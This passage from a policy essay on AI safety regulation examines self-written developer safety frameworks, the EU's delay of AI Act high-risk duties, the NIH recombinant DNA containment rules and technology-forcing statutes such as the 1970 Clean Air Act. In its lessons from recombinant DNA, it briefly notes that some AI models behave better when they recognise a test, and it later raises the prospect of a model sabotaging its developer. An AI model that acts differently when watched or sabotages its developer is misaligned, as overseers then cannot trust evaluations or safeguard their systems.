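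Companies can also keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the framework the statute requires. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. The duty to comply applies to the framework published under the statute, so a company could put its ambitious goals in the voluntary policy and promises that are easier to keep in the legal one. Outsiders therefore can't assume that an attorney general could enforce a promise in a company's safety policy, though the company may have an innocent reason for the split, such as keeping legal text apart from aspirations. The ban on misleading statements offers some protection, since it also covers a developer's claims about how it manages catastrophic risk.

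Accountability is also weak because the developer decides what its framework requires. Williams and Freund complained that, under its new policy, Anthropic sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses what to redact, and so is "grading its own homework". The Illinois audit partly addresses this, because an outsider will judge some of the developer's work. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework and the law's other requirements. In the imaginary case, an auditor who arrived after the amendment would find that the company had the SL3 security its framework now required.

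*The FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is meant to close that gap. Under the bill, licensed outside organisations would assess whether a very large developer's framework is adequate for keeping catastrophic risk acceptable. These organisations would still have to decide what "adequate" means, and they would probably hire from the same small group of experts as the developers. But the bill would separate whoever writes the requirement from whoever judges it, which none of the three state laws does.

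Amodei no longer thinks disclosure is enough. In the same essay, he argues that the risks are now clear and calls for mandatory outside testing in four areas, including automated AI research, and for government power to block dangerous models. His position weakens the expertise argument for leaving everything to developers, because the head of a leading developer now believes governments can specify more.

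The argument does not apply equally to every part of a conditional rule. Engineers know far more than legislators about how to protect model weights, which is a good reason to let them write that part and revise it often. But a legislature doesn't need to know anything about tamper-resistant chips to decide whether a company may lower its own requirement the day after a model crosses the threshold. California, New York and Illinois allow this and give the company 30 days to explain.

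## What the EU did when its AI standards were late

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or border control, were due to meet a long list of requirements from 2 August 2026. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, had another year. As the date approached, most of the technical standards explaining how to comply were unfinished. The EU postponed the requirements through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

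### Why three years were not enough

On 22 May 2023, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to start work, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Act did not become law until more than a year later, so the drafters were working from a text that legislators were still changing, and the Commission had to issue an amended request in 2025.

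The process is slow even when the law is settled. After the expert committee finishes a draft, the public comments on it, the national members vote, and then the Commission reviews it. In *What happened*, Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, gave two reasons to expect delay. The committee was one of the largest and most diverse in memory, so agreement would take time. The EU was also asking for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art".

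The second problem is harder to fix. A committee can meet more often to settle its disagreements, but someone has to develop a method before the committee can standardise it.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later told the Ombudsman that they had found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission's checklist required a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests to be reproducible.

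Borrowing an existing standard didn't always work. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, could cover the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It decided that the standard's concept of "risk" and its overall aim were too different from the Act's, so the committee had to write its own standard.

The standards bodies missed their original targets for 2025. In October of that year, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They now aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, after the duties were due to start in August.

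### Guidance, authorities and assessors

Developers also lacked official guidance on which systems counted as high-risk. The training company AI CERTs noted that the Commission failed to publish it by February 2026. A company in a borderline case couldn't be sure whether the duties applied to it.

Many member states were late too. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had named the single contact point that the Act required by August 2025, according to FoxxeLabs' *European Parliament Votes Today on Critical EU AI Act Delays*.

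The shortage of approved assessors could have had the most drastic effect. Under the original Act, the developer of a biometric system can generally assess the system itself only if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications. If neither exists, an outside body designated under the Act must do the assessment. If no such body is available either, the developer could not lawfully put a new system on the market. This would have been an implicit pause, caused by missing standards and assessors rather than a decision that biometric systems were too dangerous to sell.

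The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, includes a stopgap for AI built into products. Assessors already approved under certain product laws may also assess the AI, subject to conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin, so the assessors will need full designation by then.

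### A conditional start or a fixed date

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to a decision, which it would issue, confirming that developers had adequate support, such as harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. The duties would begin six months after that decision for stand-alone systems and twelve months after it for systems built into products. If the decision came too late or not at all, they would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

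Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both rejected the conditional start but kept the Commission's final dates. The negotiators' table of 8 May 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows the three positions side by side. How much this change matters in practice depends on when the Commission would have issued its decision.

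| Commission confirms support | Stand-alone systems, conditional start | Systems in products, conditional start | Fixed dates adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 1 April 2028 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

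The conditional start could have made the duties begin earlier than the dates the legislators chose, but not later. Under either design, the duties would eventually begin even if the standards did not exist.

Legislators gave fairly brief reasons for choosing fixed dates. Two parliamentary committees backed the dates in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9 "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, wanted "predictable, stop-the-clock" rules. In June the full Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release, *AI Act*, again said the postponement was meant to prevent legal uncertainty.

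This argument is reasonable. A company can plan staff, testing and product launches around a known date, but the Commission's design might have given it only six months' notice. The condition was also vague. Developers had no good way to predict whether the Commission would decide that guidelines alone were enough or wait for every standard.

Fixed dates also give companies that help draft the standards more reason to work quickly. Under the conditional design, those companies could have gained some time by working slowly. With a fixed date, slow work leaves them with legal duties and no agreed way to fulfil them. But this works only if companies believe the date will hold. The original deadline of 2 August 2026 was also fixed, but legislators moved it, as the US Congress had done when railways missed a safety deadline. Companies that prepared for August 2026 therefore spent money earlier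 than they needed to, which those that bet on a delay avoided.

The legislators tried to prevent a repeat by writing in the preamble that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but they set no consequence for failing to do so.

Fixing the dates probably delayed protection by some months at most. To bring the duties for stand-alone systems forward, the Commission would have had to confirm support before June 2027, and the standards bodies didn't expect to finish the delayed drafts until late 2026. But if the Commission had chosen to rely on guidelines, the duties might have started considerably sooner.

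### The opposite of a pause

This case differs from a conditional rule for frontier AI because the high-risk duties begin on a calendar date, whatever AI systems can do by then. Nobody has to interpret ambiguous test results to find out whether a threshold has been crossed, and a developer can't influence the date by reporting a lower score. The EU was late even though it had the easier task of preparing for a date it had chosen itself.

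By default, companies could keep selling and using high-risk systems without the safeguards the Act would require, instead of having to stop. The EU extended this period by 16 months for stand-alone systems. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still applied, but the Act's specific duties on matters such as risk management and human oversight did not.

For some systems the exemption will last much longer. If a developer lawfully puts at least one unit of a system on the market before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The European Parliament and Council based this on a grace period already in the Act. A company that launches applicant-screening software in November 2027 could still be selling it in 2032 without ever having complied. It might also avoid a major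 redesign, even one that made the software fairer, because the redesign would trigger all the duties at once. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private employers have no such deadline.

A similar clause in a rule on frontier models would exempt precisely the models that developers released during the readiness gap.

One provision of the same amending law has a much stricter default, under which a developer without the required safeguard may not put its system on the market. The provision bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It covers systems made for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer has no "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. The legislators did not wait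 for a harmonised standard, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026, about four months after the law took effect.

So the EU was willing to make a product's sale depend on a safeguard it had described only by its result. It had two advantages that a legislator writing about sabotage by AI would lack. The harm was already happening, and developers had tools such as content filters and refusal training that could reduce it.

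### What critics and supporters made of the delay

Public-interest groups argued that fundamental rights depend on timely enforcement, AI CERTs reported. They were right about timing, since duties that begin in 2027 do not help a person whom biased software rejects for a job in 2026. The legislators said they were easing compliance without reducing the protection the Act seeks to achieve. They left most of the requirements for high-risk systems intact, so the claim is roughly true of the requirements themselves, but it is hard to defend for people whom those systems assess before the requirements apply.

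Legislators supported the delay because they thought that starting on time without standards, guidance or national authorities would add compliance costs that outweighed the benefit of keeping the original date. Another argument for the delay was that authorities in different countries might interpret the same requirement differently. Banks welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the amendments as following "sustained industry pressure" and doubts about whether the EU could produce its guidance in time.

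Some critics thought the EU had done too little for companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". On this view, a delay helps only if someone uses it to correct the requirements.

A separate dispute was about who was writing the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts represented. It wanted the standards bodies to publish their working documents and the experts' affiliations, and it wanted consultants to name their clients.

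The European Commission replied that the work needed people with industry expertise, and that strict rules on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI systems. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. But the number of experts from each group is weak evidence of who does the drafting, and some of the "independents" may be consultants with clients in the industry. The Commission was poorly placed to check, because the only affiliation it could see for each expert was the national body that had appointed them.

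It also argued that draft standards are not yet part of EU law, so the public's right to see the law doesn't extend to them. This may be legally correct, but by the time a standard takes effect, the important choices have already been made. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The same month, civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

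### The standards at the end of 2026

EN 18286, the standard for quality management systems, was among the first finished. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, just over three years after the Commission's first request and three weeks before the original deadline. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date it entered into force.

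The standard will not give developers any legal protection until the European Commission approves it. The Commission must also approve the other standards, so even if CEN and CENELEC finish them by the end of 2026 as planned, developers of stand-alone systems will have less than a year to work with approved versions.

If some standards are still missing on 2 December 2027, the duties will apply anyway, and developers will have to show in some other way that they comply. The Commission could prepare for this by writing common specifications now. But when it answered the Ombudsman's inquiry, it had no plans to do so, and intended to reconsider only if the finished standards proved inadequate. It would then start writing the specifications with the deadline close or already past.

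## Recombinant DNA: containment levels fixed before the experiments

When the EU's standards were late, developers could carry on without them. American biologists chose the opposite default in 1976. Under their rules, a researcher who wanted to put a mammal's genes into bacteria had to wait until somebody built a weakened bacterium and the government certified it.

To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts DNA from two sources, joins the pieces and puts the result into a living cell, which copies the joined DNA each time the cell divides. The DNA that carries the foreign piece is called the vector, and the cell that receives it is called the host. In most early experiments the host was the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

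### From a voluntary halt to written rules

Concern about recombinant DNA began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning in 1971. He wanted to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and then put the hybrid into *E. coli*. A colleague warned him that this bacterium lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed that step. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is an insider's account, as Fredrickson later issued the rules as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research.

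By the summer of 1973, new enzymes had made it easy to join almost any two pieces of DNA. Scientists at a conference in New Hampshire asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the Academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974, his committee called on scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria or other cells.

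Scientists were to hold off until somebody had evaluated the hazards better, "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". So from the beginning, the halt could end either because researchers learned that the danger was small or because they built a safeguard.

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Early discussion was mostly about physical containment, such as sealed rooms and safety cabinets. On the second day Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, led a session on biological containment, which meant using hosts and vectors that would die outside the laboratory. One group stayed up that night and designed a safer vector on paper by morning. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, offered to build a strain of *E. coli* that would destroy itself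 if it escaped, according to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*.

On the last morning, an overwhelming majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards, ending a general pause of about seven months. The conference recommended that nobody attempt the most dangerous experiments yet. Only about five people voted against the full statement, among them James Watson, who had signed the 1974 call for a pause. The next day, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

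The halt resumed for some researchers when NIH issued its own, considerably stricter guidelines on 23 June 1976. Under the wording agreed at Asilomar, a researcher could put the part of SV40 that does not cause cancer into *E. coli* with minimal containment, but the NIH guidelines required one of the two highest physical containment levels. Scientists who had already made bacteria under the Asilomar rules had to ask NIH for special consideration if the new guidelines required more containment for those bacteria.

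### Which experiments needed which protection

The guidelines combined four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) with three levels of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). The physical levels roughly matched the government's existing classes for handling germs. The name of Anthropic's ASLs follows the same tradition.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory with open benches and good technique |
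| P2 | Restricted access during experiments, a steam steriliser in the building, and safety cabinets for work that throws many droplets into the air |
| P3 | Controlled entry, air that flows inward, and safety cabinets for all work with open vessels |
| P4 | An isolated, sealed facility where staff work through gloves in gas-tight cabinets and shower before leaving |
| EK1 | K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with an ordinary approved vector |
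| EK2 | A deliberately weakened K-12 host and vector, with at most one cell in 100 million keeping the foreign DNA going in tests of harsh conditions |
| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness further tests had confirmed in animals, including primates or people, and in other relevant environments |

The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) assigned these containment levels to experiments mainly by the source of the foreign DNA. The next table covers "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher inserts random pieces of an organism's DNA without knowing what they do.

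| Source of the DNA put into K-12 | Containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Most plants, and insects bred in the laboratory | P2 and EK1 |
| Adult tissue of cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Adult tissue of primates, including humans | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
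| Animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Organisms that were themselves more than a low-risk hazard | Banned |

The guidelines also banned the deliberate release of altered organisms. A researcher who had purified a piece of DNA and shown it to be free of harmful genes could usually work at one containment level lower.

The committee based the ranking on a guess that DNA from close relatives of humans was more likely to carry something that could harm humans, such as a hidden virus. It admitted that, without data, the hazards could only "be guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon". It required each kind of work to start at the highest containment and allowed a lower level only on evidence that the risk had changed or the methods had improved. It also promised to review the guidelines at least once a year.

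One calculation in the same document helps to explain why biological containment was so attractive. NIH supposed that 1 organism in 100 escapes from a laboratory, that 1 in 10,000 of those survives, and that 1 in a million of the survivors settles somewhere it can multiply. Together these give

10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²,

or one in a trillion, even if every later step towards harm is certain. That sounds negligible, but a litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so on average one would get through. If a weakened strain cut survival from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, the average would fall to one bacterium for every 10,000 such cultures. No air lock or filter had to work perfectly for this to happen.

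Physical and biological containment could also partly replace each other. A researcher working with human DNA who had no EK3 bacterium could use an EK2 one in a P4 laboratory. But NIH estimated that fewer than 30 American facilities could meet the P4 standard, and that building a small new one would cost about $750,000. It had considered requiring P4 for every experiment and concluded that this would effectively ban much of the research.

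### A safeguard that still had to be built

NIH knew that some of the bacteria its guidelines required did not yet exist. In its draft environmental impact statement, published with the guidelines in September 1976, it conceded that no known bacterium had all the properties of an ideal host and that scientists still had to construct some of the permitted forms of K-12. It warned that many permitted experiments would have to wait for suitable facilities and for certified hosts and vectors.

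Curtiss's team had begun work soon after Asilomar and took roughly a year to produce a strain it called chi-1776, for the bicentennial of American independence. The culture collection DSMZ's record of the strain, *DSM 3804*, still lists it as a "safety host" that needs diaminopimelic acid. *E. coli* uses this substance to build its cell wall, and a cell that can't get it bursts as it grows. The substance is scarce in the human gut. Bile also kills the strain.

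A weakened strain could recover, because a new mutation can undo an earlier one. Curtiss reported that between one cell in ten million and one in a billion regained its resistance to bile. A litre with a trillion cells would contain between 1,000 and 100,000 that had lost this weakness. If a second, independent weakness reverted at the same rates, the litre would contain on average at most 0.01 cells that had lost both. Curtiss's patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, first filed in September 1976, recommends deleting genes outright where possible, or disabling the same function twice, so that the strain is very unlikely to recover.

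The weaknesses that made chi-1776 safe also made it unpleasant to work with. It grew slowly, and traces of detergent left on washed glassware could kill it. Researchers had to learn how to grow it before they could start their own experiments, so their wait continued after it was certified.

NIH certified chi-1776 around the end of 1976, but researchers also needed a certified vector. A team in San Francisco that wanted to clone a rat gene had to wait for one until 18 April 1977, almost ten months after the guidelines took effect and nearly 26 months after Curtiss volunteered. If Curtiss had waited for the final guidelines before starting, and the process had taken as long, the readiness gap would have been nearly 26 months instead of almost ten.

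The wait mainly affected work with the genes of birds, mammals and animal viruses. Researchers who studied bacteria, plants or fruit flies could often continue with ordinary K-12. The strictest biological level never became available and eventually disappeared. *Appendix I. Biological Containment*, from a later version of the NIH guidelines, has headings for only two levels.

### The uncertified vector in San Francisco

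Several laboratories were trying to clone the insulin gene, because diabetics depended on insulin from animals and some people expected a shortage. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene, an experiment that required P3 and EK2 containment. He had used a vector that NIH's advisory committee had approved but NIH had not yet certified. The team later said it had mistaken this approval for certification.

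Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department head, William Rutter, had discussed the problem with NIH's deputy director. Ullrich cloned the gene again once NIH had certified a different vector. Rutter and his colleague Howard Goodman announced the result at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt.

The public learned of the violation in the autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the California scientists had admitted breaking the rules, and that others in the field were asking how they had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer. The newspaper placed the violation in the experiment the team had announced in May, but the announced gene came from the second attempt, which used a certified vector. Still, the repeat took at most five weeks, and Ullrich had presumably learned a good deal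 from the first attempt.

The certified vector was technically inferior to the first one and less safe, but for a few months the rule required researchers to use it because its paperwork was complete. This is a common hazard of certification, and NIH could have reduced it by letting researchers use a vector provisionally as soon as the committee had approved it.

The episode also shows how heavily the scheme depended on scientists' honesty. NIH could end the funding of a laboratory that broke the rules, a penalty severe enough to make a scientist hesitate to confess. Rutter did tell a senior official, but the first public reports came four months after the press conference. The bacteria are not known to have harmed anyone, though outsiders could not have checked this at the time.

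### A month at Porton Down

Human insulin was harder to work on, because the guidelines put human DNA in the same class as that of other primates. With no EK3 bacterium available, Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard needed a P4 laboratory. In the summer of 1978 the group flew to England to use one at Porton Down, the British centre for biological warfare research.

Accounts differ on why Gilbert's group went to Britain for the experiment. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) said the experiment was possible only there, because regulations were less stringent. Gilbert recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* that the group went where it could get access to P4 laboratories. Scientists there changed all their clothes, showered on the way in and out, and kept gas masks within reach in case an alarm went off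 and the whole laboratory had to be sterilised. British rules may have made permission easier to get, but these precautions were strict, and the scarcity of P4 space in the United States explains the journey at least as well.

The group worked at Porton Down for a month and failed. It had started with genetic material from a human tumour that made insulin, and planned to recognise the human gene by its resemblance to the rat gene, which it already had. It found rat insulin instead, because one of its tubes had been contaminated. Harvard's biohazards officer afterwards told researchers to clean their glassware with acid. The group had only one chance at Porton Down, whereas in an ordinary laboratory it could have thrown the material away and started again the next week.

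Genentech, a small new company, had meanwhile avoided the strictest containment because its collaborators assembled the genes for insulin's two chains from chemicals instead of taking DNA from human cells. *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) credits Genentech with being the first to synthesise and patent human insulin, but warns against treating the three groups as direct competitors, since the university departments and the company had different goals. Containment was therefore only one reason why Harvard was not first. Still, a rule based on the source of the DNA favoured groups that could get the same result from a different source, and in this case their method was probably safer as well.

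### How the levels came down

Evidence that K-12 was fairly harmless predated the guidelines. At Asilomar two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson concedes that the conference moved too fast to absorb such calculations. In 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn K-12 into a dangerous germ by accident.

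Two further findings also suggested that the risk was lower. In 1977 biologists discovered that stretches of unrelated DNA interrupt many animal genes. Bacteria can't edit these out, so a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to produce a working protein in *E. coli* than people had feared. NIH scientists also put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself.

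Curtiss, who had built the required safeguard, later argued that most people did not need it. He had supported the moratorium and wanted to tighten it, but he came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and urged NIH to relax the rules, according to the National Library of Medicine.

NIH still took about a year and a half after Falmouth to loosen the guidelines substantially, in revisions that took effect in January 1979. A year later it eased the rules for K-12 again. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies used that strain. Most work with K-12 is now exempt from the guidelines. University of Georgia's *Escherichia coli strains and the NIH Guidelines* explains that the strain lacks several structures needed to attach to the gut.

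Chi-1776 was essential for only two or three years, about as long as it took to build and certify. Relaxing the rules would probably have taken longer if Congress had written the containment levels into law, as several bills in 1977 might have done. NIH had warned in 1976 that legislation would be too inflexible, because the containment requirements would "surely require timely revision".

### How much of this carries over

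The scheme named a missing safeguard, set a numerical test for it, let an outside body decide when the safeguard existed, and made researchers wait until then. Most did, and the wait was short. Those writing recent AI rules have struggled to do the same.

The test was much easier than the ones AI developers face, because a scientist can starve a hundred million bacteria and count the survivors. Some AI models behave better when they recognise a test, a problem that doesn't arise with bacteria. Security against state attackers is closer to chi-1776 because engineers can plan and build it, but it costs far more and the attackers can adapt.

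NIH also paid for much of the research, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding money, without any new law. No AI regulator has that power. In 1976 the guidelines bound only work that NIH supported. Other federal agencies then agreed to require them too, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but private companies followed them voluntarily. Johnson, a scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly, recalled in 1983 that his company had stopped work until after Asilomar. A company could afford to stop when commercial products were still years away. A leading AI company doesn't depend on a government grant, and it would give up revenue if it stopped now.

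Biologists at Harvard and San Francisco were racing each other, and the uncertified vector suggests how much speed mattered. But a laboratory that came second lost only credit, and its rivals at other American universities had to follow the same rules. Foreign governments mostly copied the NIH guidelines or wrote similar ones. The important exception was the Soviet Union, whose delegates at Asilomar praised the unity of science across political borders while their government was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The moratorium did not slow that programme, and few people in the West knew enough about it to cite it as a reason to continue the experiments.

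The main limit of this lesson is that K-12 turned out to be so harmless that the history can't show whether chi-1776 and P3 laboratories would have contained something dangerous. A few laboratories broke the rules without consequences, but that would have been equally true if the rules had been useless. The low hazard also made the rules easy to phase out, because each new finding allowed NIH to relax them. With AI, the evidence has sometimes pointed to greater danger, as when OpenAI decided in 2026 that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. A scheme that works well when findings are reassuring might still fail when a necessary safeguard is late.

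### What critics have said about Asilomar

During the conference, Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and that the halt should continue until the public had a say. The organisers had invited people mainly for their expertise in the research, so the people judging its dangers were largely people who wanted to do it. The participants also considered only accidents, not deliberate misuse. NIH's 1976 statement mentioned sabotage and biological warfare, but only as hypothetical problems.

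Other critics thought that the organisers had invited the wrong experts. When one panel proposed elaborate restrictions, Anderson asked which of its members had handled germs that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted to having too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists. Involving more of the public might well have prolonged the halt, whereas more specialists in infectious disease might have shown earlier that much of it was unnecessary.

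Defenders reply that who was invited matters less than the fact that scientists stopped promising work before anyone was hurt and agreed on terms for resuming it. Fredrickson adds that a fair judgement must ignore what people learned later, which rules out both faulting the conference because no disasters occurred and crediting it with the medicines that followed. This rule is good for judging whether the participants acted reasonably, but it is less useful to someone designing a new scheme, who needs to know how often such fears come true.

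Histories written around the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 focus more on money. In this account, the early cloning experiments raised commercial hopes as well as fears, and by the late 1970s other concerns, including who would own the results, were displacing safety. That makes the relaxation look less like a pure response to evidence. The two explanations are compatible, since the findings about K-12 were sound and many of the people citing them also stood to gain.

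The government did respond to the complaint about who made the decisions. When it loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978, it also enlarged the NIH advisory committee and added more members from fields such as law, ethics and public health, although by then the committee had fewer experiments left to restrict.

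## Statutes that required technology before it existed

NIH set no deadline for building its weakened bacterium, and researchers waited until it existed. American legislators have more often set deadlines, requiring carmakers, railways and waste companies to adopt technology that did not exist yet or that nobody had used on the necessary scale.

Statutes that require technology before it exists are called technology-forcing laws. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) defines the strategy as a mandate that firms can't meet with existing technology. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) adds that an experiment or pilot must already have shown the technology to be feasible. Much of the security that protects model weights would fit the council's narrower definition, but proof that a capable model won't sabotage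 its developer would not.

The four statutes below differ most in their defaults.

| Statute | Requirement | Original deadline | Default if the technology was late | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act amendments, 1970 | Cut car emissions by about 90 percent | 1975 and 1976 models | No sales of new cars, unless the regulator granted a one-year suspension | Full cuts 5 to 18 years late |
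| Rail Safety Improvement Act, 2008 | Automatic train control | End of 2015 | Penalties for running trains without it | Finished five years late |
| Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments, 1984 | Treat hazardous waste before burying it | In stages, 1986 to 1990 | A ban on burying the waste, with limited variances | Standards largely on time |
| California's nuclear law, 1976 | An approved way to dispose of high-level waste | None | No new nuclear plants | Still waiting |

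### The car industry and the one-year suspension

Congress had already seen a regulator wait for the technology in California. In the early 1960s, the state could require exhaust controls only after certifying that practical devices existed. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) recounts that in March 1964 the carmakers told the state they could not install such devices before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from outside suppliers. By August the carmakers had found that they could fit their own devices to the 1966 models.

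None of the suppliers' devices went into those cars. According to the Air & Waste Management Association (2009), many independent developers then left the field, complaining that California's process was too unreliable to justify the investment.

On 31 December 1970, Congress required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from their 1975 models to at least 90 percent below the levels allowed for 1970 models. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. The Senate sponsor, Edmund Muskie, accepted that industries would be "asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time", as the National Research Council quotes him.

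A company couldn't sell a model that failed the test. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend a limit once, for one year, if four conditions were met. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest or public health. The company had to have made all good-faith efforts and had to show that effective technology would not be available in time. Finally, neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information could indicate that the technology would be available.

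Five companies asked for a suspension in 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused them all. He had data from about 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had been on the road for the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply. He therefore relied on a prediction:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor.

For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions, the EPA used an average factor of 0.80, which meant that emissions would fall as the cars aged. The Academy had used 2.5. With the EPA's factor, a car that emits 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 at 50,000 miles, within the limit of 0.41. With the Academy's factor, it would emit 0.75 and fail. The prediction of whether the technology would be ready therefore depended on the choice of factor, which the EPA had not properly explained.

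Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester challenged the EPA's decision in court. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals sent the decision back to the agency. The court held that the companies had shown the technology wasn't available, and that the EPA had not shown its prediction was reliable enough to outweigh their tests.

An EPA official defended a strict approach to suspending the limits. The official argued that the EPA could relax the limits later if it wrongly refused a suspension, but probably couldn't withdraw one it had wrongly granted, because companies would be relying on it.

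The court answered that relaxing the limits late would hurt the company that had prepared best. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors. If Ford equipped its factories for the strict limits and General Motors then failed to meet them, the EPA would probably relax them to what General Motors could meet. Ford would be left with more expensive cars that drove less well. The same could happen to an AI developer that paid for SL4 security early if the requirement were later relaxed for its rivals.

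The court also thought the EPA's theoretical power to shut the industry down would "undoubtedly never be exercised", because about one American job in seven depended on car production. It saw the one-year suspension as a "safety valve" that made the limits for 1976 more credible. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could assess technical predictions at all. He would have required the EPA to let its critics challenge its methods before it decided.

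Ruckelshaus granted the suspension on 11 April 1973 but set temporary limits in its place. His decision, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), made the limits in California strict enough to require catalytic converters on every new car sold there, about a tenth of national sales. Manufacturers would learn to mass-produce converters for California before they had to fit them nationwide. The temporary limits for the rest of the country were looser, but still about 83 percent below what a car without controls emitted.

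The law achieved a great deal in its original year. According to the National Research Council, more than 80 percent of new 1975 cars had catalytic converters. According to a *Science* article reprinted in Muskie's *Clean Air Act* (1975), General Motors said as late as 1973 that converters were out of the question for its 1975 models. It then put them in 85 percent of its cars and found that they improved fuel economy.

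### When the threat of a shutdown reached Congress

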